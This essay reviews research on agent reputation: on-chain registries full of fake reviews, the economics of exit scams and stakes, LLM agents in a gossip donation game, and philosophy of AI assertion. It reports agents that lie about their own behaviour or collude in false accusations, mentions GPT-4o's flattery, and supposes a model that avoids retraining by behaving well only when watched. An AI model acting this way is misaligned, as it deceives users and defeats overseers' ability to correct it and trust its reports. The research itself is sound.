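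*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every entry in the first two registries on three blockchains, from their launch in late January and early February 2026 until 13 May. The third registry had not yet launched.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid registration file and at least one service address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
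| Reviewers who appear to be coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback once the fakes are gone | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of manipulating a reputation, in dollars | 0.055 | 0.0042 | 0.0027 |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,000 registered agents offered a service that a client could try to use. The ban on rating one's own agent does little, because an owner can rate it from a second account. Clients learn nothing from an agent's good ratings if its owner could have written them all. Most ratings were also not connected to any transaction that a reader could verify, and reviewers used scales that nobody could compare.

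The registries grew quickly after May but did not become much more informative. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025), a survey with figures up to 1 September 2026, counts 530,266 registrations and 505,567 pieces of feedback. A single address had written all the feedback on the Gnosis blockchain. The survey concludes that the registries certify that records exist, but not that the records mean anything.

### When a good name is worth stealing with

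An owner who can easily replace an agent's name has less reason to protect it, as Friedman and Resnick found for people in online communities. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) add that a good reputation increases what an agent can steal, because people trust it with more business. Their model compares the income an agent would earn by staying honest with what it could steal immediately before starting again in a worse position.

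Suppose an agent handles 1,000 dollars of other people's money a day and keeps 2 per cent, or 20 dollars. One day its owner has it take the whole 1,000 and then registers a new agent. If nobody trusts the new agent for 30 days, the owner loses 600 dollars of income and comes out 400 ahead. If it takes 60 days to earn trust, he loses 1,200 and would have done better to stay honest. Ignoring the lower value of later money, he breaks even at 50 days. The break-even point is the same if the agent handles ten times as much, because the theft and the lost income both grow tenfold.

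The time it takes to rebuild a reputation is therefore crucial, and fake ratings that cost a few cents can greatly shorten it. Gatta and colleagues distinguish how good an agent's ratings are from how long a record supports them. When buyers give weight to a long record, a new name is less valuable, but honest newcomers also have to wait longer to be trusted.

Another remedy is to have the owner deposit a stake, which he loses if the agent cheats. In the 30-day case, a stake of 500 dollars would raise his loss to 1,100 and make the theft unprofitable. That stake would be far too small if the agent handled 10,000 dollars a day, so it has to grow with the amount the agent handles. Gatta and colleagues point out that staking also makes honest work more expensive, which may lead an honest agent to put less effort into it.

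A stake is a way to punish cheating without damaging anyone's reputation, and so is escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the work is done. ERC-8183, a standard proposed in February 2026, lets a client deposit payment for a task and an evaluator decide whether the agent receives it. Both methods depend on somebody judging honestly whether the agent cheated. Both also cost the owner money, and the owner can decide to be honest without the agent caring about its reputation.

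### Language models that gossip

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the agents themselves respond to reputation. Their agents play the donation game, switch between donor and recipient each round, and never meet the same partner twice. Only the two partners see whether the donor helped. In the version with gossip, the recipient then sends the whole group a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism.

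Zhu and colleagues first worked out what agents should do if they care only about their own payoffs. If the game has a known last round, a donor gains nothing by helping in that round, because no later partner can reward her. Since everyone will refuse in the last round whatever happened before, nobody has a reason to help in the round before it either, and so on back to the first, even with gossip. If the game has no end but there is no gossip, refusing is still best, because future partners won't know that the donor refused.

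In an endless game with truthful gossip, helping can pay. With d as the discount factor, a donor who always helps can expect

−c + d × b − d² × c + d³ × b − … = (d × b − c) / (1 − d²).

If she refuses once and everyone then refuses her, she gets nothing from that point on. Helping is therefore at least as good as refusing if d is at least c/b. When b is three times c, d must be at least a third, meaning a payoff has to keep at least a third of its value from one round to the next.

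This makes cooperation possible but not certain. If everyone refuses to help regardless of the gossip, no single agent gains by helping, so universal refusal is also an equilibrium. Recipients also have no positive reason to tell the truth, because their messages don't affect their own payoffs. Odouard and Price's first model has the same weakness.

The strategy in the proof also has the same flaw as image scoring, because truthful gossip counts against an agent who refuses a known refuser. The group could avoid this by excusing such refusals, as simple standing does.

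Zhu and colleagues then ran the game with agents built on eight language models from 2024 and 2025. They told the agents that the game had no end and that d was 0.99. The table shows how often donors helped, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Type | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o Mini | Chat | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8% | 60% |
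| LLaMA 4 Maverick | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | Reasoning | 0% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | Reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Reasoning | 0% | 69% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0% | 98% |

Gossip raised cooperation in every model. The results for Gemini and Qwen3 varied widely from run to run, perhaps because a group can settle into either of the two equilibria.

The version with a known last round helps to separate agents that respond to incentives from agents that are simply helpful. The reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, mostly refused to help even when there was gossip, as the theory predicts. Some chat models still helped most of the time, so their cooperation in the endless game is weaker evidence that they were protecting their reputations. The reasoning models also helped more when d was higher, and they mostly criticised donors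 who refused, whereas the chat models mostly made neutral comments.

### Agents that lie

Zhu and colleagues also added an agent that always refused to help and never sent a message. The others helped it less and less as reports of its refusals accumulated. In another test, two agents refused to help anyone, praised each other and made false accusations against the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the two liars, because they compared the gossip with their own experience and gave less weight to accusations that didn't match it.

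Two liars who also cheat every partner are fairly easy to catch, but a car dealer who treats his customers well and lies only about his competitors would be harder to catch. Agents in the donation game have little reason to lie this way, because they don't compete with the agents they talk about.

In a further test, donors could report on their own behaviour. The stronger reasoning models mostly helped and reported it honestly. Weaker models sometimes refused to help but reported that they had, and they received lower payoffs.

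When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a score of 0 or 1, cooperation fell sharply unless they told the agents that 1 was the good score. Even then, several AI models cooperated less than they had with messages. Theoretical models of reputation that use such scores assume that everyone already knows what they mean.

### A stake written into the prompt

Zhu and colleagues told each agent that it was self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and that its only objective was to maximise its own payoff over the rest of the game. They also told donors that the recipient would publish a permanent message that all future agents could read. They did not tell any agent to cooperate or protect its reputation, but the better agents worked out for themselves that a good reputation would increase their payoffs.

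But the agents' stake existed only in the text, and a lower payoff had no effect on the model that produced their decisions. The text also described an endless future, but agents that always refused ended with a score of −4 (acts of help minus refusals), so each agent made only four decisions as a donor. The experiment therefore shows that language models can reason about reputation when given a goal that depends on it, but not that a deployed model cares about its own reputation.

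The car dealer could add a sentence to his agent's sales instructions telling it to protect its reputation, and Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that a capable model would follow that instruction. But the agent would care about its reputation only as long as he wanted it to, and he could delete the sentence if he planned to retire next month.

A more telling experiment would give agents ordinary customer-service instructions that explain that customers will rate them but leave out payoffs. If these agents made fewer false claims than agents not told about ratings, their concern for reputation would have to come from their training.

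### Learning to protect a name

Training can produce a concern for reputation if researchers reward it. *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats the ones that bring reward. Its agents form opinions of the agents they can see, then average these with the opinions of agents within a certain distance. By changing this distance, Wu and Silva could keep opinions private, spread them locally or share them with everyone.

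They used two games. In one, agents in randomly chosen groups play the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the other, called Harvest, agents move around a grid collecting apples, which grow back only if some are left nearby. Agents can also use a beam to put each other out of play for a while. In earlier studies without reputation, agents stripped the field bare at first, then learned to preserve apples by knocking out their rivals. With gossip, the agents collected more apples, attacked each other less and left more apples to grow back. In both games, how far the gossip travelled affected how much the agents cooperated.

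Wu and Silva made an agent's reputation part of its reward, so a bad reputation was a loss in itself, whether or not anyone acted on it. The study shows how developers could give agents a concern for reputation, but not that agents would develop one on their own.

Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, tested this by rewarding an agent only with its payoffs in the donation game. Learning from payoffs is difficult because the penalty for refusing to help is delayed and indirect. The agent refuses one partner, that partner reports it, and much later a different agent reads the report and refuses to help the first. Most learning methods can't tell which earlier act caused the loss. The four that Lin and colleagues tried for comparison treated every partner alike whenever the best strategy was to treat them differently.

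Their own method has the agent build a model of how the others judge and respond, using only publicly visible behaviour. The agent then calculates how a slight change in each action or message would alter those judgments and eventually its payoff. It reached 99 per cent of the payoff from full cooperation. It learned to treat partners according to their records and worked out which signals meant approval without being told.

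This agent needed neither a written goal nor a special reward for a good name. But its partners already punished refusals according to fixed rules, such as simple standing or stern judging. Lin and colleagues showed that an agent can learn to get along in a community that enforces honesty, not that a group of agents would create such a community. The agent was also a small program built for this game, and it needed a specially designed learning method. Training a language model on people's ratings of single answers teaches it nothing comparable, because those ratings don't include what later customers do after hearing about a lie.

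### Whether a speaker with nothing to lose can assert anything

Some philosophers think an AI model's lack of a stake affects whether it asserts anything at all, as well as how honest it is. To assert something is, roughly, to present it as true and to answer for it if it isn't. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that an entity can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and the people it deals with can sanction it. They think some language models trained for accuracy may meet the first condition, but that none meets the second.

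*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) sets out three conditions that Butlin and Viebahn place on sanctions. Listeners must track the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. A chatbot may meet the first two conditions, since people can track how often it is right and developers adjust chatbots using people's ratings. But Butlin and Viebahn say that a chatbot has no interests, so nothing can be bad for it.

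They illustrate this with a thermometer that has a complaint button and cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. Its users track its accuracy and it responds to their complaints, but few people would say that it makes assertions or that the complaints punish it.

The weakest step is the claim about interests. Butlin and Viebahn don't define an interest exactly, but they say a system would probably have to be conscious or care about some features of itself or its surroundings to have one. Zhu and colleagues' agents pursue a payoff and change their behaviour when a bad reputation threatens it. If that counts as caring, they may meet the third condition. If it doesn't, Butlin and Viebahn have to explain how a goal in a prompt differs from a desire, and why the difference matters for assertion.

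One can also doubt that a speaker needs something to lose, since a dying man who will never need his credibility again can still say who robbed him. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that losing credibility can harm beings of his kind, even if it can't harm him now. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses their argument and makes the similar point that it is unclear what a machine without interests would need rights for.

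Williams and Bayne give three reasons to think that chatbots might assert things. A chatbot arguably has the function of informing people. It can switch between stating facts, asking questions and telling stories, and people mind a falsehood only when the chatbot presents it as fact. It can also defend what it has said or take it back. Williams and Bayne conclude that chatbots make proto-assertions, which have only some of the features of assertions or have them only partly.

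They compare chatbots to toddlers. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day seems to be telling her parents something, even though she may only half understand the words and losing credibility isn't bad for her in any robust sense. If her answer is partly an assertion, a chatbot's may be too.

The comparison between chatbots and toddlers is weakest on sanctions. Parents treat a toddler's words as early assertions partly because she will grow into someone who answers for what she says, and a chatbot may never become answerable in this way. Williams and Bayne also acknowledge the worry that their account might make a thermometer a proto-asserter. Unlike a thermometer, a chatbot can explain and withdraw its claims, but these linguistic abilities don't give anyone a way to sanction it.

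### Whether the company is the one speaking

Another view is that a company makes assertions through its chatbot, much as a father can make a request through the daughter he sends to buy flour. This fits the tribunal's decision against Air Canada. Williams and Bayne object that a general-purpose chatbot usually has no clear principal, meaning a person or company it speaks for. For example, when a chatbot tells a user that a film starts at eight, nobody at the developer decided to tell the user that.

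Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, develops this objection with an imaginary assistant called Alexa 2.0, which keeps learning after its owner buys it. If it orders socks instead of chocolate, Amazon owes the customer an apology. But suppose it promises to turn the oven on at six and forgets. Its manual warned that it needs time to learn, and Amazon's technicians find no defect. Löhr argues that neither Amazon nor anyone else is then responsible for the broken promise.

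Löhr argues that chatbots create a speech act responsibility gap. When someone makes a promise or states a fact, they owe something to the person they are talking to. A user who says that Alexa "promised" therefore implies that somebody owes her something, but nobody can be held to the promise. Löhr thinks that people must either widen their idea of responsibility to include some chatbots or accept that chatbots don't really speak, which would leave people without words for what chatbots do. He prefers the first option.

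His argument is weakest where he excuses the company. He accepts that Amazon would be responsible if Alexa made racist remarks, although Amazon can predict a particular racist remark no better than it can predict that Alexa will forget an oven. If selling a product that might make such remarks makes Amazon responsible for them, selling one that makes unreliable promises could make it responsible for those too. He also leaves out options between his two, such as proto-assertion. People already say that a broken clock "says" noon without holding the clock to that claim.

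Löhr's proposal would also do little to deter falsehoods, because a user could sincerely blame Alexa without depriving it of anything it cares about. By contrast, a person who publishes a chatbot's text under their own name has something to lose. The online essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues that people who publicly assert something should stake some of their reputation on it.

Listeners can use a chatbot's record without settling whether the chatbot has a reputation of its own. People can learn from a thermometer's false readings not to rely on it, even though the thermometer doesn't care about its record. Bad ratings can also eliminate an agent, if owners stop running agents that lose customers and copy those that keep them. The surviving agents would then tend to behave in ways that customers reward, even if none of them cared about reputation. Some animals' signals stay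 honest in a similar way, because dishonest signallers leave fewer offspring. But selection by customers favours agents that seem honest to them, so it does nothing about lies that customers never discover.

### Training compared with punishment

It is misleading to say that a developer punishes a dishonest model by retraining it. Retraining is like recalibrating a thermometer after complaints, which makes the thermometer more accurate even though it has nothing to fear.

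| | Punishing a dishonest dealer | Retraining a dishonest model |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | His customers and neighbours | The developer |
| What changes | What he expects to lose by lying | The model's parameters |
| Who becomes more honest | The dealer, and others who hear about it | Every copy of the new version |
| When it fails | When he thinks nobody will check | When the training rewards false answers |

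A dealer who loses customers for lying still has the same desires. He tells the truth because he expects lying to hurt him, and he may lie again to a tourist who can't hurt him. Training changes an AI model's tendencies directly, and it doesn't require the model to remember its lie, foresee a penalty or have a lasting identity. It can also correct thousands of copies at once, whereas punishing one dealer affects the others only if they hear about it and become afraid.

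Training has a detection problem too, however. If the people who rate a model's answers fail to notice a false one, they may reward it. The dealer who escapes detection merely keeps his gain, but a model rewarded for a falsehood becomes more likely to produce others like it, in every copy, as happened with GPT-4o's flattery.

Training and punishment can also overlap. Lin and colleagues trained an agent to respond to the threat of losing help. A model that understood that false answers lead to retraining, and wanted to avoid retraining, would be treating it as a punishment. Like the dealer, it would then have reason to behave well only when it expected somebody to check.

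The most important difference for listeners is who controls the punishment. A car buyer who learns that she was cheated can take her business elsewhere and warn her friends, whatever the dealer thinks. A chatbot's user can press the thumbs-down button, but the developer decides whether and how that rating affects the next version. For most errors, the developer and the user both want a more accurate model. But the developer has no reason to train away a falsehood it profits from, such as an exaggerated claim about its own products. The user can then only switch to another product, complain publicly or go to a regulator.
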